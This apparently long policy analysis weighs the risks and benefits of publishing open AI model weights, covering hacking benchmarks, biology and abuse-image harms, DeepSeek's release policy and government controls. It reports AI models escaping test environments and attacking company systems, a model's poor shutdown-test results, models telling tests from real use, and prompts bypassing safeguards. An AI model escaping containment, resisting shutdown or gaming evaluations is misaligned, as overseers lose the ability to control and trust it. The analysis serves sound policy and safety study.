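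But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given initial access. Real networks may be harder, since The Last Ones has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that the model was clearly better than GLM-5.2 at long attacks, but solved none of the problems in Irregular's hardest set.

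| Open-weight model | Released, 2026 | ExploitBench score | Comparable closed models in hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | 24% | Those of 4 to 7 months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32% | Well below the leading ones |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 54.4%, in Z.AI's own test | Those of 6 to 7 months before October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October, weights in November | Not given | Claude Mythos 5, from June |

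In Z.AI's results, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding known flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but trailed it at building attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). GLM-5.3 also lagged the leading closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it a score of 160 in October, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), when the leading closed models had reached 171. They warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

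A lag of six to seven months is about twice the 93 days that Raschka measured for general ability in December, although he tested a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that this model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same while open models have become more capable. The risk can therefore rise even if the lag stays constant, because open models gain the abilities that closed models gained a few months earlier.

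Comparisons of ability alone may understate the risk an open release adds. In the Kimi K3 study, the testers switched off the filters on the American models, which the public can't do. When an open model catches up with a closed one, many attackers can use that level of ability without restrictions for the first time. AISI also made no special effort to get the best results from the open models in its July tests, so a group that fine-tuned one for hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, might get better results.

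Attackers can also afford more attempts with a cheaper model. AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could have run DeepSeek's model about 71 times for the price of one Claude run, though it made less progress each time.

Firefox's source code is public, so attackers can see a security fix before most users receive the update containing it. In an experiment at Epoch AI, Lee (2026), *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks could steal files from a person who visited the attacker's web page, even if they clicked on nothing else. Skilled programmers could already do this by hand, but using the model is cheaper and requires less skill, which raises *N*, the number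 of people who can attempt the attack.

### What attackers have used so far

Attackers can misuse AI models without having open weights. Most of the detailed evidence of misuse concerns hosted models, because their providers can read the logs. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Anthropic's first year of threat reports covers 832 misused accounts. Of these, 67.3% used Claude, a hosted model, to write malware, and 6.5% used it to move through networks they had already broken into. In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign whose operators had built software around Claude that let it carry out several stages of an attack by itself.

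Nobody has similar logs for models that people run themselves. Mishcon de Reya points out that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. Comparing the number of known cases would therefore make open weights look safer than they are.

The clearest official account of open models in real attacks is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published in November 2026 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It describes a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC as saying that attackers combine freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorized access to hosted models. The NCSC doesn't estimate how many attackers use each, but some of the rise would probably have happened without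 open weights because attackers could also use resellers.

The tools make attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. They can find a forgotten password or an unprotected server in minutes that might once have gone unnoticed for years. But according to the NCSC, the attackers aren't finding new kinds of weakness, and the tools give them no ability that a typical attacker couldn't get elsewhere. The tools are also easy to detect for now, and ordinary good security would prevent nearly all the attacks the NCSC has seen. Attackers can try many more targets, but a company that installs updates and protects its passwords can still keep its own risk low.

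Some other reports don't make clear whether the attackers used an open-weight model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government in which researchers found "open-source AI agents", but open-source agent software can also run on a closed model.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his argument from earlier that autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of its first Mythos model in April. He judged that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of damage. Then researchers disclosed a wave of critical software flaws in October. At the end of that month, Lambert still largely held his view, but he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine"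 was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies manage software.

Lambert's test is useful because it compares a prediction with what happened. But a month or two is a short time for attackers to build tools around a new model, and victims often discover a break-in long after it happened. The October flaws are also inconclusive, because both defenders and attackers search for flaws, and somebody has often started fixing a flaw by the time it is disclosed.

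### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders have used open models too. According to eWeek, when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, it published a list of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. It gave selected security partners access first. A developer that does this before publishing the weights gives maintainers time to fix flaws that attackers with the same model might otherwise find.

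Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes how an AI model escaped from its test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's working systems. The model was OpenAI's, and the other company was Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organization, calls that claim overstated.

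Delangue is right that defenders can share what they learn, but each company still has to install a fix on its own systems and check that they still work. One attacker can use the same flaw against thousands of companies at once. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more from AI for now. An attacker can let an AI agent act on a company's systems more freely than the company itself safely can.

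Defenders therefore need more than access. An earlier NCSC assessment, covering the period to 2027, concludes that capable open models probably make it easier to build tools for both attack and defense. A well-staffed security team may gain a lot from a new model, but a small clinic with no security team may gain nothing and still face the extra attacks.

### Biology

The gap between attack and defense could be much wider in biology. In July 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued on the company's website that sufficiently capable models might help people quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it, he wrote, would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the United States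 authorized the first vaccine that December. Making enough doses and vaccinating people worldwide took much longer, and millions died in the meantime.

This comparison strongly supports the claim that defense would be slow, but not the separate claim that models make an attack fast or likely, for which the evidence is weaker. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, on writing laboratory procedures and on working out why an experiment failed. Such advice could replace part of an expert team. But someone who wants to make a weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which written questions don't test.

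The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the models provided it. The most direct evidence would come from uplift trials, in which one group attempts a task with a model, another with only the usual resources, and researchers compare the results. For safety, these trials have to use harmless substitute tasks, so even a clear result would leave some doubt about how much a model would help in a real attack.

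Open-weight models add to the problem in two ways. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with, and people who have the weights can remove the remaining refusals.

Estimates of the added risk are also much less stable for biology than for hacking. Suppose an attack would kill a million people. If a release raises the yearly chance of one by 1 in 100,000, it adds 10 expected deaths a year. If it raises the chance by 1 in 1,000, it adds 1,000. No current test can distinguish these two cases, although they might lead to opposite decisions. People who disagree about open release in biology often disagree about this probability, which nobody has measured.

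### Sexual-abuse images

Open image generators are already causing harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, citing sources that include the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material. A hosted service can block requests for this material and report the people who make them, but no service can do either when an offender runs a model at home. The images can harm real children, because offenders make some of them from photographs of children they know.

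Open release helps defenders far less with AI-generated child sexual abuse material than it does in cybersecurity. A company can use a hacking model to find and fix its own weaknesses, but public access to an image generator doesn't make children safer. Investigators may learn from the models how to detect synthetic images, but they don't need a public release for that. Offenders already have older models, so publishing another of the same quality may add little risk, but a much better image or video model could add a lot.

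Developers can reduce the risk by filtering abuse images and other sexual material out of the training data. This harm came from models with few of the abilities that worry people about frontier models, so safety tests that cover only hacking and weapons would miss it. The size of the harm is uncertain, since Bengio and colleagues find that there is still little systematic data on how common or severe such AI-generated content is.

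### What open weights have done for safety research

Many experiments on how models fail need access to the weights. Clarke and colleagues used the open-weight Qwen3-8B to show how clean data can bring out a hidden backdoor, and much of the research on removing safeguards depends on fine-tuning a model freely. Casper and colleagues write that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model near the frontier. AISI warns about the risks of open weights, but its Model Transparency team relies on them for some of its work.

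Open weights also make research easier to check, because other researchers can repeat an experiment on the same version years later. Researchers who download a model don't have to ask the company whose product they are criticizing, whereas a company with a closed model can usually choose which outsiders get access and on what terms.

A fair comparison should count the marginal benefit of a release as well as its marginal risk. Researchers who study backdoors in small models can use the hundreds already available and gain little from a new model with trillions of parameters, which few universities could run. Other problems appear mainly in more capable models. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Researchers studying this behavior need models that show it, so a strong new open model can be much more useful to them than another small one.

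### The letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 turned these questions into a public dispute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration was considering sanctions against Chinese laboratories. More than 200 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined later. Anthropic did not sign, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, published his reply on July 27.

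Both sides had money at stake. Many signatories sell chips, host open models or build products on them, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety arguments to protect its business. Amodei answered that he had never supported a ban on open weights. He said that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

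The two sides agree on several facts. The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei accepts that open models widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good.

The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. This is true, but a company can provide them without publishing weights, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. However, such a program leaves out any organization the company doesn't select, and in June Lutnick's order cut off even the selected ones. Open weights give less well-connected defenders a model that nobody can take away, though it is usually some months behind the best.

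Amodei takes the letter to mean that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The signatories write only that open models "broaden defensive capability", which could be true even if attackers gain more. But to argue against restrictions, they still have to show that defenders gain more, or at least that the other benefits outweigh any net gain to attackers. For hacking, Chismon's view that attackers benefit more in the short term supports Amodei.

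The signatories also warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure, which someone could breach or misuse without outsiders noticing. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of prompts that could each bypass the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for many kinds of request. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June showed that depending on one provider can be a problem even when nobody attacks the model. When people rely on only a few models, a failure affects more of them but is also easier to fix.

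According to the letter, openness may also improve safety because more people can examine models and develop safeguards. The research described above supports the point about examining models, but the point about safeguards is weaker because a criminal running an open model can switch them off. New safeguards may do more good on hosted models, or for users who want them.

The two sides disagree most about what should justify a restriction. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when the damage grows gradually and defenders can respond, as with many cyberattacks, but it is a poor rule for a possible pandemic because nobody could withdraw the weights after the first attack.

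Testing also can't settle everything Amodei wants it to. A laboratory can measure whether a model finds flaws or explains a biological method, but it can't predict how many criminals will download the model or how quickly hospitals will install security updates, and the balance between attack and defense depends on both. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger's warning that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Amodei also says testing would have to be global to work, and Chinese companies published all four open-weight models in the table of hacking results.

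## How developers decide whether to publish weights

After training a model, a developer can publish the weights, sell access to the model as a hosted service, or start with the service and publish the weights later. Developers have no common standard for making this choice. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, pointed out that one company could consider a model too dangerous to publish while another freely published it after minimal testing. Several developers have written down how they decide.

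Most developers' procedures follow the same outline. Testers measure what the model can do in a few dangerous fields, ideally after removing its safeguards as an attacker would. They compare the results with what other models can do, with a description of harm the company considers unacceptable, or both. A committee or a senior manager then approves the release, delays it, limits access to selected users, sends the model back for engineers to remove a dangerous ability, or keeps the weights private.

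### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on December 3, 2026. The company restated its commitment to open weights and said it wanted to manage the risks of publishing them without losing the benefits. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site 观察者网, reported the next day that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. The article relied on copies that users had saved. The reason for the removal is unclear, so the rules may still change.

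The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few people who make important decisions. Loss of control means humans can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model, for example because it copies itself or resists changes to its goals.

In each field, testers have to answer three questions: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, illustrates the second question by distinguishing a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so from one that does. The lack of a harmful tendency is less reassuring when the weights are published, because someone can fine-tune the model to have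 it.

The answer to the third question can differ between hosting a model and releasing its weights, so DeepSeek approves the two separately. Filters on its servers count in favor of the hosted service, but they don't come with the download, so testers switch them off when they assess the weights. In Concordia AI's shutdown test, for example, a committee could reasonably have accepted V4 Pro's results with guardrails and rejected its much worse results without them.

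DeepSeek then gives the model a level in each field by comparing it with the best open-weight model and the leading closed models available through an API.

| Level | The model's ability in the field | What DeepSeek needs before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, safeguards and the ethics committee's approval |
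| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, a written record of it and the committee's approval |

A model's overall ranking doesn't affect its level. As ChinaTechNews explains, a model that trails the leaders on average can still be among the most dangerous in one field.

A red-line analysis examines how close a model comes to making an unacceptable outcome possible. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework sets five kinds of red line for the four fields, based on where people use the model, who or what could cause the harm, and which ability would make the harm possible.

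*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the remaining steps. For L2 models, DeepSeek has to prefer safeguards that still work after release and consider releasing the model in stages. Staff record how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain they are and why, how much risk the model adds, and how much it contributes to the accumulated risk. DeepSeek also expects its license and acceptable-use terms to cover the four fields. It has mostly used the MIT license, which bans no uses, so it would need additional terms to restrict use in those fields.

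The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, its members come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. The teams that evaluate a model must be independent of those that manage its release.

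If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). If DeepSeek goes ahead, it has to publish a model card that describes the model, lists the risks assessed, summarizes the results and explains the decision to release. After the release, it can only watch for reports of problems and warn users.

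### An invented model under the policy

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model that is unusually good at programming. The company's testers give it 100 pass-or-fail tasks in each field, with the server-side filters off. The invented scores below show how many tasks each model completed.

| Field | New model | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 81 | 70 | 80 | L3 |
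| Chemical and biological weapons | 52 | 58 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 64 | 60 | 71 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 35 | 48 | L1 |

DeepSeek might approve the hosted service fairly quickly, since it can filter requests for help with hacking and close the accounts of people who keep making them. But because the model is L3 in one field, DeepSeek can't publish the weights without showing a safety margin in that field, even if the model is harmless in the other three.

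The analysts therefore turn to the red line for cyberattacks, which we can suppose is the ability to let one person with little training shut down a hospital's network. In further tests without filters, the model breaks into small, poorly defended networks in three of ten attempts, but never into a network where human defenders respond to alarms. The committee has to decide whether the model is far enough below the red line to release. It might approve the release and record why if most hospitals have such defenders, but it should refuse if few do.

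If the committee refuses, engineers could try to remove some of the model's hacking ability and test it again. If its score fell to 74, it would be L2 in that field, and the committee could approve it without the documented margin that L3 requires. The engineers would have to check that fine-tuning didn't quickly restore the ability. DeepSeek could also keep this model as a hosted service and publish a weaker one.

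The scores are also less precise than the levels suggest. When two models each complete about 80 of 100 tasks, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, so DeepSeek couldn't tell from this test whether its model was slightly better than the best closed one or clearly worse. The closed model's filters might also have lowered its score by blocking some tasks. A cautious committee would treat a result this close as L3.

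### Zones, stages and abilities held back

Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework (Tse et al.) sorts models by their remaining risk rather than their rank. A model is in the green zone if its risk is broadly acceptable even after someone modifies it for misuse. Its developer can publish the weights with basic documentation and a way for users to report problems. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving approved researchers access first or by offering a hosted service while it evaluates the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a model turns out to be in the red zone after its weights are public, hosts, download sites and likely victims have to help limit the damage because the developer can't do it alone.

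Four things determine the zone: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what a skilled and well-funded group could get out of the weights, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the combined risk from the first three exceeds what society can withstand. The invented model could move from yellow to green without any change to its weights if hospitals improved their defenses. Tse and colleagues also argue for a lower threshold for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can't publish weights for careful users without also making them available to criminals.

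The framework leaves out loss of control on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows publishing weights makes this risk worse. DeepSeek's decision to test for it seems wiser. V4 Pro's shutdown results come from a single benchmark, but they are a reason to keep testing for this risk.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model through its API. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good practice, but Z.AI helped write the framework, so the company is partly judging its own work.

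MiniMax restricted some abilities of M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, in its general release, and plans to provide them separately to a small number of Chinese research institutions. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes what the company says it found during training and testing. M4 broke modern, peer-reviewed encryption schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken. It also found serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and combined several flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, which the company then strengthened.

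How well this protects anyone after the weights are released depends on how MiniMax restricted the abilities. Trained refusals would be easy to remove, and filtering the training data is difficult because hacking relies on general programming skills that MiniMax presumably wants to keep. The arrangement also leaves out foreign defenders, who would face attackers using the public version without access to the stronger one. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent also plan to reduce the hacking ability of their most advanced models because of the risks of open release.

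Özcan and colleagues propose a stricter principle: a model should be only as open as its developer's demonstration of its safety justifies, with full release allowed only on credible evidence that the risks can be controlled. DeepSeek's policy, by contrast, requires only the ordinary assessment for a model weaker than the best open one, so most of the burden of proof falls on models that match or exceed it. Özcan and colleagues would also have AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity help set the thresholds. They don't accept the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence that current practice is safe.

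Their principle is hard to apply to the strongest models, because no test can prove that a model is safe. No developer could publish a frontier model if "credible evidence" meant proof. If it meant instead that testers had tried hard and found nothing alarming, the proposal would be closer to DeepSeek's rules for L2 and L3, except that outsiders would help decide what counts as alarming.

### Meta, OpenAI and Google

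The large American developers based their safety frameworks mainly on fixed levels of danger that apply to both open and closed models. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, and would not release one that gave significant help toward such an attack until it had reduced the risk. "Uniquely" implies a comparison with existing tools, much as DeepSeek's levels do.

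Özcan and colleagues note that when Meta published the weights of Llama 4 two months later, it released no assessment of the model against this framework. Meta had never committed to releasing one in the framework. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether Llama 4 was safe to publish by Meta's own standard, though it may well have been.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous field. Many of these safeguards, such as monitoring and account bans, work only when the model runs on OpenAI's servers, so it would be very hard for the company to publish the weights of a High model. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the worst-case tests of gpt-oss and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions stayed below High.

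Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats weights mainly as something to protect from theft. It recommends stronger security for models with more dangerous abilities, because someone who had the weights could remove the safeguards. Publishing the weights would defeat that protection. For its open Gemma 3 models, released in March 2025, Google ran extra tests of whether they could help someone make harmful substances and reported a low risk.

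OpenAI's fixed level has an advantage over DeepSeek's ranking because the definition of High stays the same when a competitor releases a better model. However, the framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High model without comparable protection. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, make the adjustment to its safeguards public, and judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

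### When a rival publishes first

DeepSeek's levels can change without any change to the model. Suppose the committee refuses to publish the invented model, and a month later a competitor releases an open-weight model that completes 82 of the hacking tasks. DeepSeek's model, which completes 81, is now below the best open one, so it falls from L3 to L1 in that field. If rivals also overtook it in manipulation, DeepSeek could publish the weights under its ordinary procedure, with no red-line analysis or committee vote.

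The upper boundary also moves. Each time a closed developer releases a stronger model, some of DeepSeek's L3 models become L2. If closed developers slowed down, the boundary would stay where it was, and more of DeepSeek's new models would reach it.

DeepSeek can reply that withholding its model would then protect nobody, which is largely true of a single release. The policy also requires staff to record the accumulated risk, which might lead them to stop a release that looks harmless by comparison. But DeepSeek hasn't set a limit on accumulated risk. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether a series of small increases in risk calls for a stricter threshold.

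The simplest improvement would be to require a red-line analysis for every capable model, including those at L1, even if another company has already published something worse. Comparison with rivals would then determine only how much extra scrutiny a model gets.

### Who checks the company

Under DeepSeek's policy, its own employees run most of the tests, estimate the safety margin and vote on the release. Some committee members come from the product and operations teams, which may be under pressure to ship. 刘 doubts that companies will keep self-imposed safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests. Özcan and colleagues argue that outsiders can't verify whether a company has followed its own framework or whether the framework works.

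DeepSeek has taken some steps to address this. It separates evaluators from the people who manage releases, and its model cards have to give reasons. It also submitted V4 Pro to Concordia AI's independent tests, some of which had unflattering results. But the committee decides for itself whether to invite outside experts. DeepSeek also doesn't promise to publish the full analysis of the safety margin for its strongest models, according to ChinaTechNews. A customer might learn that DeepSeek found a margin without learning how large it was.

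DeepSeek has good reason to keep part of such an analysis private, because a detailed account of how far a model can help with a biological weapon, and where it fails, would help someone build one. It could instead show the analysis in confidence to outside evaluators who are free to publish their conclusion. Tse and colleagues recommend a third-party audit before the release of any open model that exceeds the closed frontier, a threshold roughly equivalent to DeepSeek's L3.

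### What a delay achieves

A staged release usually ends with the weights being published, which is as irreversible as publishing them immediately. The delay is useful only if people act during it. Security partners can fix software flaws that the model finds, and testers may discover a problem that leads the company to cancel the last stage. A few months can make a difference to software security but would do much less to protect against a biological weapon.

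The developer must also still be able to decide against publishing at the final stage. A company that has announced a date for the weights will find it awkward to cancel, especially if customers have made plans. Moonshot had announced a date for Kimi K3's weights before government testers examined the model. If a company promised only to decide by a certain date, it could more easily withhold the weights if testing found problems.

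Tse and colleagues defend staged and limited access because it preserves many of the benefits of openness, such as outside scrutiny, without the full risk of letting anyone download the weights. This defense is strongest if access can stay limited, because publishing the weights later only delays the full risk. Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications quoted by Ma, describes the new Chinese rules as "stricter release thresholds for frontier systems" rather than an end to open release.

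### Thresholds without numbers

DeepSeek relies on expert judgment to decide when a safety margin is large enough. Tse and colleagues also recommend an overall judgment rather than separate tests with pass marks, and Meta's standard of "significant" help is no easier to measure. Two honest committees could reach opposite decisions from the same results. It is also hard to show that a company has broken such a flexible rule. 程 counts measuring the safety margin among the problems the whole industry still has to solve.

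Developers can reasonably argue that a fixed score would ignore the defenses around a model, so a hacking tool would count as equally dangerous before and after hospitals updated their software. Tests also go out of date quickly, and a score that seemed alarming in January may be ordinary by December. A developer that knows the pass mark can also train its model to stay just below it on that test while the underlying ability keeps growing.

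But a company could set some numerical limits and still use its judgment. DeepSeek could say, for example, that it will not publish a model that completes a named simulated attack in more than one of ten attempts after testers spend $100,000 fine-tuning it for hacking. The committee could still refuse a model that passed. DeepSeek could replace the test if it became outdated, but outsiders could see that the limit had changed and ask why.

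## What governments can and cannot restrict

A government can try to restrict an open-weight model at six points, from the chips used to train it to the copy on someone's laptop. Before the model is published, a rule only has to bind a few large companies, but afterward it has to cover everyone who hosts, uses or stores the files.

| Where the rule acts | What it could do | Who could evade it | Cost to lawful users |
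|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and training | Slow down new models | Developers that smuggle chips, rent them abroad or use Chinese ones | Later models, checks on chip buyers |
| The decision to publish | Keep dangerous weights private | Developers in other countries, leakers | Delays, and useful models that never come out |
| Download sites | Remove a model from where most people look | Users of file-sharing networks and foreign sites | Harmless derivatives removed by mistake |
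| Cloud providers | Stop large-scale use of a banned model | Owners of enough hardware, customers of foreign clouds | Identity checks and less privacy |
| Business users | End open commercial use | Criminals and individuals, but few established companies | Higher prices, rebuilt software |
| Private copies | Punish possession or misuse afterward | Almost anyone who keeps quiet | Searches, and legal risk for researchers |

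### Chips and training

Inspectors can count chips more easily than files. The United States limits sales of the most advanced chips to China and uses the Commerce Department's Entity List to cut off foreign companies that might pass them on. Suppliers need a license to send American technology to a listed company. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the department listed Singapore-based Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia in November 2026 and will normally refuse licenses for them. The department cited a significant risk that they would divert chips to unauthorized users, but didn't say that any had.

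Washington has also restricted some advanced computing located outside China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* (2026) reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027, and that Moonshot's release gap could grow from six months to a year or longer. These are forecasts, and launches are also delayed for other reasons.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often developers get around the controls. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with banned Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026, *White House*), but the head of Nvidia disagreed.

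Chip controls don't restrict weights that are already public, and they slow closed models as much as open ones. They may also encourage open release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that a Chinese start-up with few chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, companies elsewhere can run the model for users.

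### Publishing weights under American law

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them for now. It found too little evidence of added risk to justify limits, and wanted the government to keep collecting evidence so that it could act if the evidence changed. The strongest open-weight model at the time was Llama 3.1. Two years later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network.

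American export rules generally don't cover technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and posting files on an open website normally meets that condition. A developer might therefore need an export license to send private weights to one customer in Shanghai, yet it can post the same weights publicly without one. A model license that limits redistribution might weaken the developer's claim to this exclusion.

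In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations under export control for the first time. The rule exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department could still send a letter like the one that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 before a developer publishes a model's weights, but the developer could argue that export rules don't apply to published weights at all.

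The government could remove the exclusion for weights, as it once did for encryption software, though that precedent isn't encouraging. In the 1990s Americans exported the source code of the encryption program PGP as a printed book, which the rules allowed, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) finds that controls on software and data have generally worked far less well than controls on physical goods. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) still thinks export controls can be useful at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

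#### The federal review and the White House accord

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 calling for a framework to test advanced models before release. Under the voluntary review that followed in August, developers can give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before launch, Fortune (2026) reported. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the plan left out open models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies they were considering adding open models.

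The exemption therefore covered the Chinese releases that worried the US government most. It also rewarded developers for publishing their weights, the less reversible choice, by letting them avoid the review.

The White House accord of September 29 is broader on paper. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI agreed to four layers of control over frontier models: internal monitoring of a model's abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since promised to hire the auditors by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

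The accord's reported terms don't mention open weights, but they apply to training as well as deployment. They should therefore cover a frontier model that Meta or Google plans to publish, at least until it is uploaded, and the auditor could examine the decision to release it. The deployment terms would have little effect on downloaded copies, because no company can monitor how a model behaves on other people's computers. The accord also creates no legal duty. Amazon, which published Ergo two months after the accord, did not sign it, and neither did any Chinese developer.

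### Whether weights are speech

Any American law against publishing weights would face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which forbid publication in advance instead of punishing it later. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

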